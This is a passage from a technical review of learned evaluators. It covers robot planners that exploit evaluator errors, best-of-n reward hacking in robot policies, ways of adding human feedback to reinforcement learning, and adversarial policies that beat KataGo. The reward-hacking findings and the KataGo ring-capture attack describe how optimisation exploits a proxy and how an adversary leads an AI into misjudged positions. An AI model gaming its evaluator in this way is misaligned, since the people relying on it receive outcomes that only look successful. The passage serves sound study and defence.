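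Bakshi and Bose then measured the correlation ρ between the evaluator's scores and the true returns across the planner's proposals. Held-out accuracy did not predict ρ. The drawer evaluator trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 88 per cent but a ρ of only 0.07, while the hopper's evaluator predicted individual steps in the labelled data very poorly but had a ρ of 0.66. In eleven of thirteen settings, ρ and the spread of true returns predicted the initial change in true return under search to within 6 per cent.

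In every exploited setting except the cheetah, Bakshi and Bose's evaluator ranked proposals less well in the places that hard search reached than in those the base policy visited. This casts doubt on a common assumption about systems that only rank candidates. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, concludes that such systems need good average accuracy and calibration, because the candidates come from a source that never sees the scores. Bakshi and Bose's 256 proposals fit that description at each step, but the planner's choices affect where the robot goes next.

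The failures took two forms. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner that was absent from the training clips and that the evaluator overrated. The evaluator's score for the whole episode rose while the true return fell, which is the usual form of exploitation. With human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the evaluator's score for the completed episode fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimiser's curse repeated at every step, in which each chosen plan looks better than it is and the predicted gain disappears when the planner plans again. A developer watching the episode's score would notice the second failure but could mistake the first for success.

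### How far a planner can trust its evaluator

The study also derives a limit on how much a search can lose. Suppose every proposed plan starts with a weight of 1, and the search changes plan i's weight to wᵢ while keeping the average at 1. The distance moved is:

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

Let the predicted gain be the rise in the average evaluator score that comes from the new weights, and the true gain the corresponding rise in true return. If σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error across the proposals, then:

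|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

The difference between the two gains is the average over plans of (wᵢ − 1) times the plan's error, measured from the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference cannot exceed the product of the two spreads, s and σ. An error that is the same for every plan has no effect because it doesn't change the weights. The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because the difference reaches it when the evaluator overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight.

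Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the planner shares all the weight equally among the top-scored plans, the guarantee changes with their number:

| Plans sharing the weight | Predicted gain | Distance s | Largest possible error, σ × s | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
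| 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

Choosing the plan that the evaluator scores highest gives the best predicted performance but the weakest guarantee of actual performance. This guarantee weakens as the planner considers more plans, as in Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n. Actual performance is usually much better than the guarantee, which assumes the least favourable evaluator errors.

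The search-strength rule maximises the guaranteed gain, which is the predicted gain minus σ × s. The best weights follow the same straight-line rule as Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism. The temperature λ, which now sets the slope of that line, should satisfy:

λ × s = σ

The planner can calculate s from its own weights, so it needs only an estimate of σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the evaluator's scores, no set of weights guarantees a gain and the planner should not search. When the true returns are put on the evaluator's scale, σ equals the spread of the scores multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). For the drawer evaluator with ρ = 0.07, σ is 99.8 per cent of the spread, only just below the level at which the planner should not search.

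When the rule was given the true σ at 2,042 recorded states, it never chose weights that lowered the average true return of the plans. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of the thirteen settings, but it lost heavily at the worst states, and a planner that chooses again at every step has many chances to reach one.

The theorem covers only the choice among plans at each step. It does not account for the performance lost by adding noise to the base policy's plan or for anything that happens after the plan's 20 steps. On the plate task, the choices among plans helped overall, and the loss came from later consequences that the plans did not show. Applying the theorem would therefore not have prevented that loss, even with a perfect estimate of σ.

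### What helped

In practice σ has to come from somewhere. Disagreement among five evaluators underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because evaluators trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead estimated it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If c is the share of pairs that the evaluator ranks correctly, then under a normal distribution:

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

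An evaluator that ranks half the pairs correctly has ρ = 0, so the planner does not search. With 70 per cent of pairs ranked correctly, ρ is about 0.59, and with 90 per cent it is about 0.95.

With the pairs ranked by true return, this calibrated planner opened the drawer and slid the plate in every run. Its return was 840 on the drawer task with synthetic labels, compared with 504 for standard hard search, and 959 on the plate task, compared with 436. With human labels it did not search and had a return of 852. On the hopper it reached 539, more than the base policy. But it did slightly worse than the base policy on the drawer and plate tasks, and on the window task calibration reduced the benefit of search. Calibration prevented most of the harm on the arm tasks, but it did not make the evaluator useful there.

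A deployed robot would need a person to rank the 100 pairs, and the choice of person matters. When the author who supplied the training labels also did the calibration, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer every time. Both authors called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, so the evaluator looked more reliable than it was. A correction for ties raised the first author's result to 10 of 10. No calibration can detect a mistake that the evaluator shares with the person ranking the pairs.

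The most effective remedy was to label episodes that the planner itself produced. For the drawer, Bakshi and Bose trained an evaluator on 250 synthetic labels, let the planner search against it, and then added 250 labels from the resulting episodes. Hard search then achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original clips. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among five evaluators raised the return to 975, which is above the base policy's and level with the return from 2,000 ordinary labels. As in language-model training, an evaluator works better when developers keep correcting it on the outputs that optimisation produces.

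These results come from small networks in simulation. Two people supplied the new human labels, and many of the figures are based on only 10 runs. The largest differences, such as 0 of 20 against 10 of 10, are far too big to be due to chance, but the ranking of the remedies is less certain.

### Choosing among single actions

Many robot systems use a simpler form of best-of-n, choosing the next action or short sequence of actions instead of averaging long plans. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) adds such a selector to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains its evaluator on 20 million automatically generated comparisons, in which the preferred action is the one closer to an expert's.

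The evaluator's choices kept getting closer to the expert's actions as the number of candidates rose to 64. An older evaluator, V-GPS, became less accurate beyond 8 candidates, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to exploitation. On a physical robot with 16 candidates, their system completed 60 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the policy alone. Good evaluators can therefore support fairly large searches, at least when they are trained on millions of labels covering the kind of candidates the selector will choose from.

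Bakshi and Bose's test of action selection fits this pattern. With an evaluator trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions gave returns of 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, well below the 755 and 878 from a single noisy action. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action for every number of candidates tested.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied both safety and success in models of this kind. They ran the policy π0.5 on 60 simulated cases in which a robot must handle objects without, for example, touching an obstacle or a person's hand. The policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A simulator predicted the first five control steps of each, and a fixed formula scored the predictions, weighting safety and task progress equally.

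The researchers then introduced one of three errors into this predicting simulator: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The robot still acted in the correct simulator. Averaged over all three errors, selection helped a little:

| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
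| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, imperfect simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The imperfect simulator kept about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Performance improved slightly on average but fell sharply in some settings. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as n rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. In a task of handing over a drink can, with noisy positions, completion fell from 50 per cent at n = 5 to 10 per cent at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each single-task figure comes from only ten episodes. When they ran the over-responsive tests with more repetitions, the human-safety result held, with a fall from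 77 to 64 per cent, but a similar decline in obstacle avoidance became weaker. The examples show that such losses can occur, but not how common they are.

The more general finding is that, as n grew, the selector chose more unsafe actions that it had wrongly predicted to be safe. Over 400 episodes at each n, these choices rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. They are distinct from cases where a selector predicts a violation but may accept it because the action makes enough progress, which depends on how the formula weighs safety. A rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation would not have removed the wrongly predicted actions, because no violation was predicted for them.

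With noisy positions, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 when the researchers applied such a rule to saved candidates. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe, since the count for 75 candidates includes them and the count for 5 does not.

Soft best-of-n helped modestly. With 75 candidates and the under-responsive arm, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. This safe completion rate is slightly higher than that of hard selection with the perfect simulator, though the difference is within the margin of error. A higher rate is possible because the "perfect" score looks only five steps ahead, so it too is a proxy for success. Refitting the balance between safety and progress had mixed results. With noisy positions, the fitted formula gave safety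 no weight, and violations rose.

Khattar and colleagues studied errors from a simulator and used a hand-written scoring formula. Their study shows that selection amplifies prediction errors, but it includes no model of human judgement, whose mistakes may be more systematic than random noise in an object's position.

### Training on a learned robot evaluator

Bakshi and Bose did not train a policy on their evaluators, so their results do not show whether training would have exploited the same mistakes more or less than planning did. Wan and colleagues say the question of how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned evaluator is largely undeveloped. The closest evidence is in *CriticHack*, where Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to maximise the score of Robometer, a model that judges robot behaviour from camera images.

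The task was to open the middle drawer of several. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Results were similar on a physical arm, where policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies trained on the simulator's record.

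Here too, overall accuracy did not predict the exploitation. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, this fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Under weak optimisation, any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it can replace becomes more common, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased.

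Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run on the untrained policy's own attempts. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that training would favour the wrong block, and the share of attempts that stacked that block rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

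The check should also apply to planners, because it follows from the same exponential weighting that MPPI uses. A planner that searched lightly against Robometer would probably also open the wrong drawer more often, even without training. The two studies used different evaluators, policies and versions of the drawer task, so comparing 0 of 20 successes under planning with a 10-point rise under training gives no evidence about which placement is safer.

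## Experiments in which human feedback steers exploration or action choice

In the robot experiments, the evaluator was the only check on a plan before the robot acted on it. Older research gives the agent a separate goal, such as driving a car to the top of a hill, and uses a learned model of human feedback to help the agent get there sooner. The task provides the true score. Researchers have tried many ways of adding the model. In some, its scores affect only what the agent tries, while in others they also affect what the agent learns to value.

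### A model of the trainer's approval

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches an agent and presses one button when it does well and another when it does badly. The agent uses these presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

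Ĥ, the learned model of the trainer's feedback, is closer to an estimate of long-term value than to an ordinary reward, because a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. An agent can therefore use Ĥ by looking only one step ahead. In chess, by contrast, the reward for winning comes at the end, and a learning agent has to work out which moves earned it.

TAMER agents learn quickly, but agents that learn from the task reward often overtake them later. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to differences between the two signals. Human feedback is informative but flawed, because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards, while the task reward contains little information but is correct by definition. They looked for the best way to use both.

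### Eight ways to add approval to a task reward

The task was mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The agent loses one point per time step until it reaches the top. It learned with SARSA(λ), an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the total task reward expected after taking action a in state s. Nineteen people had trained TAMER agents, and Knox and Stone used two of the resulting models, the best and one ranked near the middle. They ran each combination at least 30 times, with 500 attempts at the hill in each run.

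| Method | Use of Ĥ | Total task reward, against SARSA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Added to the task reward | Better |
| Extra feature | Given to the learner as another input | Worse |
| Starting values | Q trained to match it before learning begins | Little or no gain |
| Q augmentation | Added to Q, both for choosing actions and for updating Q | Better |
| Extra action | "Do what Ĥ recommends" becomes an available action | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
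| Action biasing | Added to Q only for choosing actions | Best with both trainers |
| Control sharing | Chooses some of the actions outright | Second best |
| Potential | Converted into a potential for reward shaping | Almost no effect |

Only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward over the run than the best trainer's TAMER agent alone. Nearly all the methods that outperformed SARSA at the end of 500 attempts also outperformed a SARSA agent that had 1,000 attempts.

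These results depend on low starting values for Q. With high starting values, trying an action can only lower its estimate, so the actions the trainer recommended soon had lower estimates than untried ones.

The weak result for potentials is surprising because potential-based shaping has the best theoretical guarantee. A potential scores states, but Knox and Stone suspect that their trainers' feedback mostly compared the actions available in a state and gave little information about which states were better.

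### Changing the choice of action worked better than changing the learning

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four successful methods again on mountain car and on a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They describe Ĥ as providing "guidance but not an objective". Three of the methods are:

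- Reward shaping: learn from R(s, a) + β·Ĥ(s, a) instead of the task reward R(s, a).
- Action biasing: take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β·Ĥ(s, a), but update Q from R alone.
- Control sharing: with probability β (or 1, if β is larger), take the action with the highest Ĥ. Otherwise choose as usual.

In all three, β shrinks after every attempt. Suppose the agent's estimates are −60 for accelerating left and −58 for accelerating right, and Ĥ wrongly gives left +1 and right −1. Under action biasing with β = 10, the agent compares −50 with −68 and goes left. If β shrinks by 2 per cent after each attempt, as in the 2010 experiments, it falls below 1 after 114 attempts, and from then on the agent goes right. Ĥ's mistake has made some climbs slow, but the agent can correct its Q estimates from the task reward throughout.

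To succeed, a method had to beat both SARSA alone and Ĥ alone, on total reward and on reward at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing did so on both tasks. On cart pole, Q augmentation also did so but scored significantly lower, and reward shaping made no significant difference even with the best β tested. Action biasing and control sharing, which changed only action selection, were also the least sensitive to β. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the update to Q.

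One reason may be that reward shaping counts an action's long-term effects more than once. Ĥ already includes the trainer's judgement of those effects, and the learner then adds up Ĥ's predictions over all its future steps. A car that keeps making approved moves without reaching the top can therefore earn more reward than one that gets there, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned reward by circling.

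Knox and Stone recorded the task reward but not how Ĥ's score changed, so their results can't distinguish exploitation of Ĥ from slow learning. The fading β also eventually removes any false incentive. The experiments support the view that steering actions uses the model more efficiently, but they are only indirect evidence that the model is exploited less that way.

In the same paper, trainers could step in at any time while the agent was learning. Ĥ's influence rose in the parts of the task where the trainer had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere, which confined its guidance to situations like those it had learned from. Both action biasing and control sharing scored higher than SARSA alone on both tasks, but with three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

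### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Action biasing still treats approval as a quantity to add to a value, and someone has to choose its weight. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each "right" or "wrong" from a teacher as evidence about which action is best. If the teacher's labels are correct with probability C, and each state has exactly one best action, the probability that a given action is the best one is proportional to:

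(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Δ is the number of "right" labels for the action minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8, each additional "right" makes the action four times as likely relative to the others. If the teacher is guessing, C = 0.5 and the labels have no effect. The agent multiplies the probability derived from the labels by its own estimate, learned from the task reward, that the action is best, and uses the product to choose an action.

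Experiments on the method, called Advise, used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher with adjustable reliability. The table gives the change in total reward over 300 games of Pac-Man, compared with learning without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward.

| Method | Every action labelled, all correct | Every action labelled, 55% correct | One action in ten labelled, all correct | Half labelled, 80% correct |
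|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Advise | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With nearly random labels, action biasing and control sharing did much worse than having no teacher, so bad advice can do serious harm even when the task reward is unchanged. But reward shaping also failed in a way that looks like exploitation. When labels were rare or inconsistent, the agent could get into endless loops, and in Pac-Man it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost arrived. Preventing this in Frogger required a smaller bonus.

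The comparison favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When Advise was given an estimate of 0.55 for C and the teacher was right 80 per cent of the time, it learned about as slowly as without a teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games but is risky in principle. A single mistaken "wrong" would then prune the action permanently, because the agent would never try it again and the teacher would have no chance to correct the label.

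A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still converts them into values. The algebra supports this. If an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets how random its choices are, multiplying those probabilities by the formula above is the same as adding τ·Δ·log(C/(1 − C)) to Q at the moment of choice. This is action biasing. The paper's advance is to calculate the weight from the teacher's reliability, so that a developer doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

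Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who judged recorded Pac-Man moves. The algorithm assumed their judgements were right 70 per cent of the time. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 354 with no teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with the people. The simulated teacher judged moves against one winning strategy and marked down moves from other winning strategies, while the people approved of any sensible move. The agent found an optimal strategy on these boards in every case, so the quality of the teaching affected only how quickly it did so.

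Both studies stored labels for individual states, which is impossible in a large task. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore train a neural network to predict whether an action is right. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter use of such a network, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions and a classifier learns to block similar ones. The task reward can't correct a mistaken block, because the agent never finds out what the action would have led to.

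### Choosing where to explore from

Human Guided Exploration removes human feedback from the choice of individual actions as well. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use it only to decide where a robot should start exploring. The method repeats these steps:

1. Take a goal state, such as a finished stack of blocks.
2. Pick a state that the robot has reached before, favouring those that a learned selector scores as close to the goal.
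3. Have the policy return to that state, then act at random for a while.
4. Relabel the attempt. If the robot was sent to one place and ended up in another, the record is still a correct example of how to reach the second place.
5. Train the policy to imitate the relabelled examples.
6. From time to time, show people pairs of states that the robot has visited, ask which is closer to the goal, and retrain the selector on their choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

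The selector's scores are used only in step 2, where a state's chance of selection is proportional to e^(α × score). This is the soft best-of-n formula, applied to states to explore from instead of answers to return. The policy never receives the score as a reward. If the selector sends the robot to a useless corner, the policy gains accurate and harmless knowledge of how to reach it.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In two, an agent navigates four rooms or a larger maze. In the other four, a robot arm pushes a puck around walls; opens a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet; stacks three blocks; or builds a small castle from four pieces (a task called Bandu). A program supplied the preferences for these comparisons, using a hand-written measure of distance to the goal.

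The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs, in each task's own units. The second method uses the same relabelled learning but no added exploration. The last two use PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the language-model experiments. One uses a reward learned from preferences, and the other uses the hand-written measure.

| Task | Human Guided Exploration | Relabelled learning only | PPO, learned reward | PPO, hand-written reward |
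|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Puck and walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

Guided exploration clearly outperformed training on a learned reward. Torne and colleagues explain that a policy trained on noisy preferences gets stuck at false peaks in the learned reward, while a policy that only explores from those peaks does not.

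### How much of the gain comes from the placement

The table's last column casts doubt on that explanation for most of the tasks. PPO with the hand-written reward had no preference errors to exploit, yet it did as badly as PPO with the learned reward on block stacking and Bandu, and about the same on the puck and kitchen tasks. The failures on those four tasks probably come from PPO and the shape of the reward, so replacing the learned reward with a perfect copy of the measure behind the labels would not have helped.

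The two navigation tasks provide better evidence. PPO succeeded in them with the hand-written reward and failed with the learned one, which points to errors in the learned reward. The comparison still isn't exact, because the two PPO policies used networks of different sizes.

Guided exploration also received the goal state, which the learned reward lacked, and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot reached it. The reward model in the PPO comparison had to represent both the goal and how to reach it. Developers can often supply a goal state for a robot, such as a picture of the finished stack, but they can't supply one for a writing task such as a condolence letter.

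A fairer experiment would keep the learning algorithm and the goal fixed, and vary only whether the learned scores are used in the reward or to choose starting points. Knox and Stone came closer to this by using the same learner and the same model of feedback throughout, but their tasks were much simpler.

### Real people and noisy labels

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries. The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the research team, and most spent about two minutes giving comparisons. The robot learned the task and did better than it had with the program's synthetic labels. Human preferences can guide exploration, then, but the paper's comparison with learned rewards used only synthetic labels, so it doesn't show how PPO would have done with the crowd's labels.

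The researchers tested noise only on the four-room task, by adding random errors to the distances the program used to make its choices. At the noise level they illustrate, the errors had a standard deviation of about 1, while the start was only 1.6 from the goal. The selector's scores then had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. The agent explored from all three and still learned to reach the goal, though it took longer. The claim that reinforcement learning on the same scores would have failed is inferred from the shape of the peaks, which the paper illustrates but does not measure.

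The selector also worked in a test where the program answered only when two states differed in distance by at least about the width of a room, although the agent took longer to succeed. Unlike Bakshi and Bose's planner, which needed the close comparisons, a selector of starting points needs only a rough estimate of which region is promising.

This method handles random errors better than shared mistakes, because random errors scatter the exploration while shared mistakes concentrate it. For example, people might consistently judge a spot just behind a wall to be close to the goal, even though the way round is long. Suppose an agent has visited 1,000 states, of which 10 lead onwards and 500 lie in a dead end that the selector scores 5 points too high. With α = 1, the agent picks a useful starting point about once in 7,500 tries, compared with once in 100 if it ignored the selector. The agent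 will eventually get there, but a physical robot may wear out before it does.

Torne and colleagues state that the policy still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is wrong or missing. That requires exploration to keep reaching new places, because relabelling teaches the policy only about places it has visited. The robot must also be able to recover from wherever the selector sends it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* mostly avoids the recovery problem by returning the robot to its starting position after every attempt. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) introduces GEAR, a successor for robots that nobody resets, and reports that the earlier selector often chose infeasible goals that left the agent trapped. With better selection of intermediate goals, GEAR solved all its simulated tasks and again outperformed learning a reward from preferences.

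### Later guides, including language models

More recent systems limit the damage from a bad guide. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model on a person's corrections and uses it to adjust the agent's actions in every second episode. The agent explores by itself in the others, so a useless guide should waste at most about half of the episodes. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) returns to policy shaping and applies it to advice that the human may be unsure of.

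Language models can now supply the advice. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a language model suggests actions in a grid world, and the agent receives each suggestion as part of its observation. About 73 per cent of the suggestions matched the best action. On one task, the agent reached 50 per cent success after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million without hints. The agent learns from the task reward when to ignore a hint. Knox and Stone tested a similar "extra feature" method in 2010, and it did worse than no guidance. They suspected the cause was their simple linear learner, in which adjusting the weight on the extra feature changed the estimates for every state at once. Their result is therefore probably weak evidence about modern networks.

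*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that vision-language models playing difficult Atari games could identify what to do but had trouble doing it, partly because of poor motor control. Such a model may be more useful for making suggestions to an agent that learns the movements itself than for playing the game directly.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) guides exploration in language-model agents. The agent writes a strategy in words before acting on it, and varied strategies lead to varied attempts. The reward depends only on whether the agent achieves the goal. Agents trained this way solved tasks on which the original model had failed even after many attempts. Steering exploration can therefore overcome one limit of a separate test, which can only pass what the base policy produces. However, the guidance came from the agent's own strategies,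 not from a model of human judgement.

Adding feedback to the reward can also work well. *GUIDE* (2024) collects continuous ratings from a person watching the agent, adds them to a sparse task reward, and trains a model to provide the ratings after the person leaves. On a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, its success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) continues this approach with preferences. Knox and Stone's ranking of methods therefore does not always hold, and a useful evaluator can help as part of the objective when the objective also rewards real success.

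Other researchers have moved learned preferences out of the objective. The earlier system RL-VLM-F used a vision-language model to judge which of two images was closer to a described goal, then trained an agent on a reward learned from those judgements. *GoalLadder* (2025) points out that such a reward is still noisy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the learned model but uses it as a potential alongside a separate task reward, so its labels can be less accurate. Because the same model can serve as either the potential or the objective, this design would also allow the comparison that Human Guided Exploration lacked, with the same learning algorithm and preferences in both roles.

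## What developers of built systems report

Developers of large AI systems rarely test the same learned model as both a search guide and an objective while keeping everything else fixed. They change many parts at once, keep what works and describe some of what failed. Their reports are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the model's role alone, but better evidence about what happens at scale and which uses of a learned model developers tried and gave up.

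### Human moves as suggestions in AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. It used a model of human judgement only to suggest moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict an expert's next move. The network correctly predicted about 57 per cent of moves outside its training data.

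The developers then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without any search, the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. They also trained a separate value network to predict the winner from positions in the copy's games.

AlphaGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, and a network trained to predict human moves influences which moves it explores. At each position in the search tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest Q + bonus. Q is the move's average value so far, and the bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network assigns to the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. When time runs out, it plays the move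 with the most visits.

Suppose two moves look equally good, but the human-move network gives one a probability of 40 per cent and the other 5 per cent. The search starts with the first move. After eight visits, that move's bonus has fallen to 0.4/9, or 0.044, which is below the other move's 0.05, so the search tries the other move. A move that people overrate therefore loses its advantage as results come in. But a move with a probability near zero may never get a visit, so the network's suggestions still prune the search a little.

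The human-move network worked better in this role than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one. The value network's predictions, however, helped the search more when they were based on the stronger copy's games than on the human-move network's games.

This makes sense if a guide mainly needs to include good candidates, while a model that evaluates positions needs to predict the winner correctly. But the paper gives no figures for the comparison between the two proposal networks, and its explanation is a guess. Since both networks were used as guides, the comparison shows which was the better guide and doesn't test whether a model is exploited less as a guide than as a training objective.

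AlphaGo also had no exact test when it chose a move. The result of the game defined success, but during the search AlphaGo had to estimate that result using a value network and simulated games. The two apparently made different mistakes, because a version that gave them equal weight won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that relied on only one.

### An opponent trained to find the value model's mistakes

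KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, searches in much the same way but learns from games against itself. Its value model predicts the winner rather than human approval, but KataGo is still a good test of how far search can make up for a learned evaluator's errors.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

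The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it.

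For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped, but slowly. The adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million. Increasing search about 2,400 times, to ten million positions, prevented only about a quarter of the adversary's wins, and one move at that setting takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

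This is probably because most of the search applies the same value model to later positions. If the model misjudges ring-shaped groups in all of them, averaging thousands of its predictions repeats the mistake. Search corrects the mistake only when some lines of play reach the capture. A deep enough search in Go will reach it, but a search over condolence letters has no equivalent correction because it never observes a real reader's response.

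The game's result is a separate test of KataGo's judgement, but it comes too late to prevent a bad move. In a proof search, by contrast, the compiler can reject a faulty proof before anyone relies on it. The setting is also harsher than ordinary best-of-n, because the adversary was rewarded in training for leading KataGo into positions it misjudges.

### Later defences of KataGo

The developer of KataGo responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer network that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

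In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The figures for December 2023 come from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the organisation FAR.AI about the same research.

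| Program under attack | Less search per move | More search per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no special defence | 97% at 4,096 positions | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 network, practised on attack positions | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 network, practised on more attack positions | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 | 42% at 65,536 |
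| Transformer network | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The two figures for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries. One adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096, so more search largely stopped that attack. That adversary had used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program it beat.

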